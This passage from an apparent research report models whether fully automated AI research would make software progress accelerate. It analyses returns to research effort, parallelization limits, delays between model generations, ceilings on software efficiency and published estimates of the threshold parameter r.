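In all these models, each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion, however small λ is, so enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible because some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are only useful if they can avoid repeating one another and combine what they learn. He proposes that effective research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by the technology for dividing and coordinating their work, whichever is scarcer.

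Suppose the largest effort a project can absorb rises as A^π. If π is one or more, the number of researchers remains the limit and the threshold stays at r = 1. If π is less than one, π replaces m, so an explosion requires λπ > β and happens more slowly. If λπ only equals β, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth stays exponential.

Trammell's model, like the simple one, rules out an explosion if software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown. It leaves the question open if software has improved faster, because past data come from a period when a shortage of researchers was probably the tighter limit. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and experiment logs at once. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, which would raise the ceiling without determining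 how fast it rises afterwards.

Almost nobody has tried to measure π. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress they make in a set time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether better coordination changes the point at which extra agents stop helping.

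### Help from other sectors

Bottlenecks raise the r needed for an explosion, but feedback from outside software research can lower it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with a technological loop, in which progress and automation in one research sector make research in the others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

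A simplified model with two sectors shows how the feedback loops add up. Suppose AI researchers work on both software and chip design, and the number that can run is proportional to the software level times chip performance. The AI workforce then grows at a rate G, the sum of the growth rates of software and chip performance. In steady growth, each technology grows at its own returns to research, r, times G. Adding the two gives G = (r_software + r_chips) · G, which holds only if the two returns sum to one. Each return equals λ/β for its sector, so growth accelerates if λ/β for software plus λ/β for chips exceeds one.

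Software progress with an r of 0.7 would slow down on its own, and so would chip progress with an r of 0.5. Together they add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of one, so growth explodes. Progress in either sector supplies more researchers to both, so each sector's workforce grows faster than it would from its own progress alone.

Automating only part of chip research also lowers the threshold for software. If AI does a share f of chip research and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution σ between their tasks is one, the condition for an explosion becomes r_software + f · r_chips > 1. If returns to chip research are 3, automating 5 per cent of it would lower the threshold from 1 to 0.85.

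The economic loop lowers the threshold too, as it does in the economy of Erdil and colleagues, where people reinvest what they produce.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work automated in other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough, a requirement similar to Tadepalli's capability condition.

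The wider loops do not bring back a software intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because they need new chips and new spending. The two-sector equations also ignore the time it takes to build those chips. An estimate of r = 0.9 for software therefore rules out an explosion through software alone, but it is weak evidence about growth once AI also designs and makes chips. Forethought's earlier non-technical piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives rough odds that each loop alone could sustain acceleration: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are the research group's judgements, and the loops with better odds are also slower.

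## Whether the switch survives delays between AI generations

In Jones's equation, every improvement adds to the research effort as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company needs months to design, train and test a new AI system before the system can do any research. Such delays usually remove the asymptote, but they leave the threshold at r = 1 unless whatever causes them also limits how much research can run in parallel.

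Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, a term he takes from population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In his example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap. The feedback gets louder in steps of that length, and a continuous equation describes it well enough. The steps in AI research can be much longer. A model might redesign its own scaffold (the prompts and tools around it) in seconds, but improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

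### Growth without an asymptote

In continuous time, if dA/dt = A · log A, A eventually grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every point in time. This growth law therefore fails what Ord calls the blow-up condition, which requires all future gains together to take a finite time. If A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three.

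Ord describes a family of such laws. Multiplying by a further factor, log(log A), gives a triple exponential, and another logarithm gives a quadruple one. None of these has an asymptote, but raising the last factor to any power above one, even 1.01, restores it. When generations take time, growth without an asymptote is the normal result of strong returns rather than a rare in-between case.

To see why, let A(n) be the software level after n generations, with each generation adding an amount that depends on the level it started from:

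A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If every generation takes the same time, the loop can complete only a finite number of them by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite whatever f is. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. The stepwise version goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and passes ten trillion after six generations. This growth is double exponential, with the number of digits roughly doubling each generation.

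Generations don't have to be equally long for this argument to work. If they get shorter but never take less than a week, software can't grow faster than it would if every generation took a week, and even then it wouldn't reach infinity in finite time.

Ord's theorem covers the remaining case, in which generations keep getting shorter without limit. Software reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and the gains add up without bound. Generation times that halve each time have a finite sum, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not.

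Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the division is between loops with and without an asymptote, but working through them also shows how little it can matter in practice. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no asymptote because its generation times have no finite sum. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, and the loop has an asymptote about a hundred years away. If both start at A = 1, the first reaches a 620-digit number after four generations, in just over two years, while the second needs about 17 years and a hundred million generations to reach 20.

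### What is left of the threshold

The power law from the continuous model translates directly into steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + k · A(n)^p, with p = 1 + ε

Dividing by A(n) gives the factor by which one generation multiplies software:

A(n+1)/A(n) = 1 + k · A(n)^ε

If ε is positive, this factor rises with every generation and growth is faster than exponential. If ε is zero, it stays at 1 + k and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, it falls towards one and growth is slower than exponential. Since ε equals β(r − 1), the switch still happens at r = 1. The table uses λ = 1 and k = 1, so the first generation doubles the software level in every column.

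| Generations completed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 76 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | about 21,000 |

In the r = 2 column, software would reach infinity under the continuous equation in the time two generations take. With discrete generations, it has improved less than fivefold by then.

This formula treats all the research in a generation as if it were as hard as it was on the first day. A stricter version runs Jones's equation during each generation, with the AI workforce fixed at its starting size:

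A(n+1)^β = A(n)^β + K · A(n)^λ

K is a constant, and the growth factor again rises only if λ exceeds β. When r is above one and software has already improved a lot, each generation raises A to roughly the power r, which multiplies the total number of doublings so far by r. At r = 2 that total doubles with each generation, and at r = 1.2 it grows by a fifth.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same threshold by a different method. In its model, time is continuous, but an improvement raises research productivity only after a delay, τ. A small extra improvement grows as it goes round the loop if the research productivity it adds exceeds the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. The ratio of this gain to this loss must therefore exceed one, and the ratio does not depend on τ. When software follows Jones's equation under full automation,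 the gain is λ and the loss is β, so the ratio is r = λ/β.

The delay does limit how fast progress can accelerate. In Burtsev's model, a small lead in software, measured in doublings, can grow by at most a factor of r per delay, however much research a company does. With a three-month delay, the lead can double every three months at r = 2, but only about every eleven months at r = 1.2. A loop just above the threshold would therefore look much like ordinary progress at first.

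Losses between generations do raise the r needed for an explosion. Burtsev assumes that only a fraction of each potential gain survives review, testing and integration into the next system, which reduces the effective r in proportion. If 60 per cent survives, an r of 1.5 works like an r of 0.9, which is below the threshold of one. He warns that the fraction may fall as the volume of AI research grows, because human reviewers and experiments can't keep up.

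### When doublings outrun training runs

Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more. Suppose that software doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes a quarter less time, as in Eth and Davidson's accelerating toy model (r is about 1.7 if λ is one). The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third takes 2.5, which is shorter than a three-month training run. The third doubling begins about eight months after the start, and in the continuous model software reaches infinity after 18 months.

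If each generation then takes three months, it has to more than double software to stay on the continuous curve. The first generation after month eight must multiply software by 2.3, the next by 3.7 and the one after that by 23. The fourth would need an infinite gain, because the curve reaches infinity at month 18, before that generation ends.

Acceleration requires much less than that, only that each generation multiply software by more than the last one did. If every three-month generation doubled the software, growth would be exponential, at sixteenfold a year. With the same returns and a first generation that doubles the software, the stepwise formula gives factors of 2, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.9, or about 53-fold in a year. Society would see larger jumps between releases, and Ord worries that such jumps would take away the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

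Ord expects a milder outcome. He finds it plausible that the generation time will fall to some minimum while each generation keeps improving software by the same proportion. Growth would then accelerate only while generations were getting shorter, and afterwards continue as a much faster exponential until software neared its ceiling. But in the stepwise power law, the proportion stays constant only if r is exactly one. If r is above one, the gains per generation keep growing after the generation time has stopped falling, and if r is below one, they shrink. The exponential phase therefore requires some other reason for the proportion to stay constant, and Ord accepts that the gains could follow a different pattern.

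### Shorter runs, and improvements between them

Developers can also shorten training runs. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this to estimate how much retraining slows progress. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software must double about five times for the pace of progress to double. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling.

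Five doublings correspond to a growth-rate elasticity ε of 0.2, and six to about 0.17. Retraining turns ε into ε/(1 + ε), which is positive exactly when ε is, so the threshold doesn't move. It slows the fastest explosions most: if the pace would have doubled after one doubling of software, retraining means it takes two.

This calculation assumes that companies can spread training across enough chips to finish it sooner. If they cannot, retraining could slow progress much more, according to Forethought, which calls the piece a rough research note. Even if they can, training runs would shorten gradually. If training time halves with every six doublings of software, a three-month run would still last about four weeks after software had improved a thousandfold.

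The note's spreadsheet model gives a longer delay. It starts with software progress about ten times as fast as today and a latest system that took 100 days to train. Under one set of assumptions, software reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If the initial training run took 30 days instead, the time with retraining falls to about 10 months. The result therefore depends on whether full automation arrives suddenly or companies have time to shorten their runs beforehand. The spreadsheet reaches infinity only because it retrains continuously. By Ord's theorem, any minimum generation time would remove the asymptote.

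The main objection to treating a training run as the length of a generation is that developers improve models between runs. They can fine-tune a finished model, give it better prompts and tools, or reduce the compute needed to run it by storing its numbers less precisely. Forethought suggests that large enough gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. Running AIs with less compute matters most in the simple feedback model because it enlarges the AI workforce almost at once.

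If these quick improvements alone had an r above one, the loop could accelerate without waiting for a new training run. Ord doubts that they would get far. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might make some progress, but he expects the gains to run out quickly while the underlying model stays the same. In that case, quick improvements would increase each generation's gain, but the loop would still have to wait for the next full run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far progress can go through repeatedly improving one model or training more efficiently, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes hold progress back.

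Starting new training runs more often would not remove the delay either. A company could start one every week, but a discovery made by today's model would still take a full run to produce a better AI researcher. Overlapping runs would also have to share the same chips.

Ord wants frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage where models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Rising growth rates alone would not show that an asymptote was approaching. If software improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would improve faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

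### When more researchers cannot shorten the wait

Adding AI researchers doesn't necessarily shorten a generation, because experiments have what Trammell calls "serial depth", meaning that some steps have to run one after another. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each chain of steps takes as long as before unless the technology improves. He gives the example of a robot factory that can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because each change has to be tested before the next one can build on it. Faster chips would shorten the chain, but a software explosion by definition runs on existing chips, so only better software could shorten it, for instance by letting researchers learn the same thing from a smaller experiment.

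Developers could not avoid the delays between AI generations by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every possible version with today's technology would require a cube so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

A fixed delay between generations leaves a loop with r above one accelerating, but a limit on parallel work can raise the threshold. Trammell's ceiling on useful research effort grows as A^π, where A is the level of software. When this ceiling rises more slowly than the AI workforce, the threshold for r moves from 1 to 1/π. This also holds when research proceeds in generations, because the ceiling then determines how much each generation can add. With r at about 1.7, growth accelerates only if the ceiling rises by more than 50 per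 cent each time software doubles. If the ceiling never rises, π is zero and growth slows down whatever the value of r, as long as new ideas keep getting harder to find.

Trammell does not predict that this ceiling will stop an explosion. Progress could also come from smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, and from teams whose members think less alike. Copies of one model currently share the same biases, which limits what a large team of them can add. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. He expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a neural network is far easier to reshape than a brain.

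## How far apart forecasts on either side of one are within a few years

For the first year or two after full automation, progress looks much the same whether r is slightly above or slightly below one. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, where ε, the growth-rate elasticity, is close to zero when r is close to one. After ten doublings, progress is twice as fast as at the start if ε = 0.1 and half as fast if ε = −0.1.

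The table below gives dates for several values of r. They are this report's own calculations from Jones's equation, not a published forecast. They assume full automation, fixed compute, a constant r and β = 1, which makes ε equal to r − 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues estimate is roughly how long better software currently takes to double training efficiency.

| r | Two doublings (4-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | Software reaches infinity |
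|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.3 months | 63 months | 188 months | never |
| 1 | 9.0 months | 45 months | 90 months | never |
| 1.01 | 9.0 months | 44 months | 84 months | after 54 years |
| 1.1 | 8.7 months | 34 months | 50 months | after 67 months |
| 1.4 | 7.9 months | 17 months | 18.5 months | after 19 months |

The second doubling takes about 4.8 months at r = 0.9 and 4.2 months at r = 1.1, a difference of 19 days. Nobody knows the current pace of software progress that precisely. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, while Davidson and Houlden start from three, partly because they measure software in a different unit, in which a gain in ability counts for more than an equal gain in headcount. All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings at r = 0.9 would take 42 months,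 less than the 45 months they would take at r = 1 with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

The gap looks different on a fixed date. Under the same assumptions, software improves by these factors:

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 26 | 93 | about 820 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | 256 | about 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 83 | about 2,100 | about 5 billion |

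The paths for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 differ by about a quarter after one year, by a factor of three after two years and by a factor of 23 after three. After five years they no longer resemble each other, because the r = 1.1 path is seven months from its vertical asymptote. The paths take longer to separate when r is closer to one. At r = 0.99 and r = 1.01, software has improved 225-fold and 294-fold after three years, a difference of about 30%.

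Tadepalli's version of this result does not depend on β. In his model, each 1 per cent added to cumulative research, net of duplicated effort, changes the growth rate by (r − 1) per cent. His central estimate of the returns to efficiency is 1.07, so doubling all the research done so far would speed up progress by about 5 per cent. His median for the lower of the efficiency and capability returns is 0.99, at which the same doubling would slow progress by less than 1 per cent. Although the two figures are on opposite sides of the threshold, he sees no meaningful difference between them, given how uncertain the data are.

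### The same r at different speeds

Chan and colleagues calculate how soon an explosion would become dramatic if published estimates of r are right. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages over three areas of AI research, which make r about 1.39. The growth-rate elasticity is the difference, 0.39, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. To keep the sum simple they add up nine, starting from 4.5 months:

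4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Five weeks would then bring as much progress as a year does at today's pace. Software would have improved about 370-fold, and the asymptote would be two months away. In any explosion with a constant r, growth reaches ten times its starting rate once 90 per cent of the time to the asymptote has passed.

The 17 months depend on λ as well as on r. Because β is λ/r, ε equals λ(1 − 1/r), so at any given r it is proportional to λ. That figure assumes a λ of 1.40, which is above the limit of one that many modellers set. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is one, growth takes 23 months to become ten times faster. At λ = 0.5 it takes 44 months, and at 0.3, the middle of the range that Davidson and Houlden use, it takes six years. All these loops would explode, but a government would have four times as long to prepare at λ = 0.3 as at λ = 1.40.

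A low λ also brings forecasts with r just below and just above one closer together. In the first table, where λ equals r, ten doublings take 63 months at r = 0.9 and 34 months at r = 1.1. When λ is 0.3, they take 50 and 41 months.

Chan and colleagues assume that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears. If either assumption is wrong, 17 months could be too short. But they also start from today's pace of progress, although they expect full automation to bring a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers. If that workforce sped up progress from the first day, every date in the calculation would come earlier.

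### The speed-up at the start

A sudden increase in research labour raises the initial growth rate, g₀, but leaves r and ε unchanged, so it shortens every doubling by the same factor.

Suppose full automation makes software progress five times faster, so that the first doubling takes 27 days instead of 4.5 months. At r = 0.9, progress starts slowing down at once, yet ten doublings take only 13 months. A loop with r = 1.2 and no initial speed-up needs 26 months. The r = 0.9 loop is therefore the more urgent problem for anyone concerned with the first thousandfold improvement. The r = 1.2 loop catches up after about 32 months, when software in both cases has improved some 300,000-fold.

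The further r is below one, the sooner a speed-up fades. With β at one and r = 0.9, a fivefold speed-up takes more than four years to fade, and software improves about ten-million-fold in that time. At r = 0.5, the speed-up is gone in under nine months, after a 25-fold improvement. Over a few years, the difference between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 therefore matters much more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.1, even though only 0.9 and 1.1 are on opposite sides of the threshold.

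Ord points out that if AI only sped up progress tenfold along the path human researchers would have followed, the world would get a decade of progress every year. He thinks that alone would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how large the initial speed-up might be. They define full automation as the point when AI could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour then rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less, because the copies share a fixed supply of chips for experiments and duplicate some of each other's work. In the simplest of their calculations, the fixed chip supply reduces a 30-fold gain in thinking speed to a 5.5-fold gain in progress. Having 30 times as many copies speeds up progress only 2.8-fold, because duplicated work reduces the gain further.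 Together, the faster thinking and the extra copies make software progress about 15 times faster.

Their other evidence is mostly the opinion of AI researchers. Five researchers, asked directly about the overall speed-up, gave answers between twofold and twentyfold, and Davidson and Houlden convert the average to tenfold for software. When the same people estimated each source of acceleration separately, the total came to 28-fold. A third estimate, 21-fold, is based on researchers' guesses that they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI that matches the best human coders speeds up progress fivefold, and AI that surpasses the best human researchers speeds it up 417-fold.

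Davidson and Houlden choose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. This is lower than most individual estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest gains before full automation. Nobody has observed research under similar conditions, so the range reflects guesses about how much ideas matter compared with experiments.

### What ceilings do

The acceleration in an explosion can't last forever, because r has to fall below one as software nears its limits. The distance to those limits determines how much progress happens during the explosion, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows that distance.

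Ord lists several limits on AI progress that could lie at very different levels. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks may be far from the best possible use of those chips. Training data could be a tighter limit because they contain little about skills that people can't put into words. Progress might also stall early because of some weakness in the system that started the process. Ord objects to discussions that assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing.

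Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before making a mistake. If that time becomes infinite, the system's success rate on the tasks in question is 100 per cent. He makes a similar point about the time horizon that METR, an AI evaluation group, uses to track progress. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly on tasks like METR's, but might still be unable to learn from a few examples or come up with original ideas.

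Davidson and Houlden build a ceiling into their model by lowering r by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of software. Acceleration stops when r falls to one, well before software reaches that limit. This happens after a sixth of the available doublings if r starts at 1.2, after half if it starts at 2, and after 72 per cent if it starts at 3.6.

This greatly changes the r = 1.4 row of the first table. Suppose the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range. By their rule, progress speeds up for about ten doublings, which take 20 months, and is then nearly six times as fast as at the start. It then slows, and by the twentieth doubling, in month 34, it is roughly back to its starting pace. With no ceiling, software would have reached infinity 15 months before that. The ceiling adds only about two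 months to the first ten doublings.

The distance to the ceiling on software efficiency is hard to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, while a human brain is thought to perform about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. By that comparison, software could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. They allow for gains from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

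The brain is probably not the limit either. It has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, but at one data point a second it takes in only about 10⁹ data points in thirty years. Language models make the best use of compute with about 20 data points per parameter. If brains followed the same rule, a well-designed system could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute, though Davidson and Houlden accept that the rule for brains may be quite different. After adding further possible gains, they put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers. They say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and is an especially large source of uncertainty.

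They say the assumption that r declines steadily could also be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen early if large gains require experiments too big for the available chips. They might also stay near their starting value until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, in which case an explosion would take software almost all the way to that limit.

### All four inputs together

Davidson and Houlden's simulation draws each of these quantities at random from a range, tracks software progress one doubling at a time, and repeats this many times. It holds compute constant and starts when AI takes over all AI research.

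| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |
| Returns to parallel labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two of these inputs, r and the returns to parallel labour (which correspond to λ), differ slightly from the quantities in Jones's equation. Davidson and Houlden treat labour and experiment compute as partial substitutes, with an elasticity of one, and include the resulting drag in both inputs. The threshold for their r is therefore one, even though research in the model needs experiments.

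They measure results in years of AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of progress in one year. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

They conclude that an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. The chances of compressing these amounts into less than four months are about 40 and 10 per cent.

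A rough calculation shows how much of this comes from r. If r were exactly one and there were no ceiling, software would keep its initial speed-up. Three years of progress in one year would then require a speed-up of more than six, and about 60 per cent of the simulated speed-ups are that large. Ten years of progress would require a speed-up of more than 20, and about 17 per cent are that large. The full simulation gives 56 and 17 per cent before rounding. Over one year, the initial speed-up alone therefore gives about the same probabilities as the full model, because the runs that accelerate are roughly offset by those that slow down or approach the ceiling.

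The same shortcut of counting large enough initial speed-ups fails over four months. Three years of progress in that time requires software progress to be 18 times as fast as recently, and about 21 per cent of the initial speed-ups are that large. Ten years requires a factor of 60, which is beyond the top of their range. The full simulation produces three years of progress in 41 per cent of runs and ten years in 12 per cent, so the most extreme bursts come from runs in which r is above one and progress accelerates. Even so, a typical run accelerates only a little, with progress becoming at most about 15 per cent faster before r drops below one when every input is at its median.

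Davidson and Houlden think that fitting more than ten years of progress into one year would require a ceiling on software more than ten orders of magnitude away, and returns that stay favourable until software is close to it. They find that combination plausible but unlikely. Fitting thirty years into one would require a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away, or a new approach to AI that does not depend on large increases in effective compute.

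Davidson and Houlden also tried two changes to the model. When AI developers have to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, the probabilities hardly change, at 57 per cent for three years of progress in one year and 19 per cent for ten. Retraining slows the simulations that accelerate, but it also softens the slowdown in the others, because developers can lengthen training runs again as progress slows. When the speed-up instead builds gradually over about five years before full automation, the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, though they attribute the rise to more generous inputs, including a median r of 1.7.

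Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its exact probabilities. Some of its assumptions make progress too slow, notably that compute stays constant. Others could make progress too fast, because the simulation never pauses for people to check that new systems are safe, and it assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. The model also assumes smooth trends, which leaves out both a radically new approach and an early end to progress with the current one. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect it to understate the chance of both very fast and very slow outcomes.

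## Why historical estimates fall on both sides of one

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input, which is exact when both rates are constant.

We therefore can't tell from the software trend alone whether r is above or below one. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every nine months, r could be 0.5 or 2, depending on how fast research input grew. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart because companies and universities kept adding researchers at a steady rate, not because r is close to one. Under full automation with fixed compute, the supply of researchers instead depends on the software itself.

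A steady trend also isn't enough to estimate λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues use an r of 1.39, which is based on a λ of 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although the theory usually caps λ at one. Ho and Whitfill concede that such values are unrealistic and attribute them to a shortage of data. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than the two separate estimates.

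On a steady trend, r can reasonably be estimated without knowing λ and β separately. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 would have produced the same history, and the same r of 1.39, as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.22. So the estimate of 1.40 is not evidence that AI researchers make each other more productive.

The ratio of software growth to research input growth is a less reliable estimate of r when growth has not been steady. Erdil and colleagues show that it works well if research input keeps rising and λ is large, but that it can be misleading if λ is small, because software growth then takes years to catch up with a change in hiring. If r is really 1.2 and the growth of research labour rises from 20 to 86 per cent a year (as continuous rates), software growth should eventually rise from 24 to 103 per cent. After three years, however, it has reached only 83 per cent if λ is one, and 41 per cent if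 λ is 0.3. Dividing by 86 gives an apparent r of 0.96 or 0.48, both below one. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown very quickly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so ratios that use only recent data may be too low.

Detailed data would make the shortcut unnecessary. Jones's equation has three unknown parameters, so fitting it takes at least four dated measurements of the software level, and more if the measurements are noisy. But for most kinds of AI software, researchers have only a single average growth rate covering several years.

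### From chess engines to language models

Computer chess is the exception. In 2024, Erdil and two colleagues studied records from 2013 onwards for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each accepted change adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

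Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI, where all three worked, called this weak evidence against "foom" and gave it more weight than its other estimates because the data were the best available. The range within two standard errors, 0.53 to 1.13, includes values above one.

Even with good data, the estimates depend on modelling choices. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and a model that allows only smooth fluctuations can give biased results. Erdil and colleagues found that the assumed pattern of random variation substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. They also report that there may be no measure of research input that fits the data significantly better than assuming that input has no effect, which is a minimal test for a model used to forecast what a million AI researchers would achieve.

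For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of authors publishing relevant papers. They started from broad assumptions about the parameters and updated them on the single data point for each field. All four median estimates were above one, but none was significantly so. Eth and Davidson list the central values as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. The range for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4. One data point per field is too little to test whether the equation fits.

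In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to paper counts in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their language-model estimate is the only one in the table below whose whole range lies above one.

| Source | What it covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | AI software, with hardware growing | none given | 1 to 4 |
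| Eth and Davidson (2025) | AI software, with hardware fixed | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI software at full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Efficiency of running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

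The ranges do not all mean the same thing. Ho and Whitfill's are 90 per cent intervals. Tadepalli's is a 95 per cent interval from simulations, and he derived the chess range from the standard error of the chess estimate. The ranges from Eth and Davidson and from Davidson and Houlden are based partly on judgement.

Eth and Davidson's best guess of 1 to 4 also allows for new abilities and for gains made after pretraining. One of the figures behind it comes from a very rough calculation about algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise treating this result especially cautiously.

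Estimates of r vary even more widely outside AI software. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated their calculation. For computer hardware, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7, which they think may be somewhat high. Most estimates for AI software, by contrast, are close to one.

### One calculation, several answers

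Tadepalli measures growth in log points, where 0.69 a year means one doubling a year. The staff counts he uses, from OpenAI and other AI companies, suggest that research labour grows by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. At that rate, r is one if the compute needed for a fixed task halves every 9.7 months.

He uses four published rates of efficiency progress. The table shows each rate, and both ends of its source's margin of error, divided by 0.86.

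| What the source measured | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | r | r across the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.50 to 2.22 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.68 to 2.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.39 to 2.42 |
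| Training gains that do not depend on the scale of the model | 0.09 | 0.10 | none reported |

The compute needed for training halves every 8.4 months in the second row and every nine months in the third. Both are within six weeks of 9.7 months, the halving time at which r equals one. The margins of error, 4.5 to 14.3 months for the second row and 4 to 25 months for the third, both include 9.7 months.

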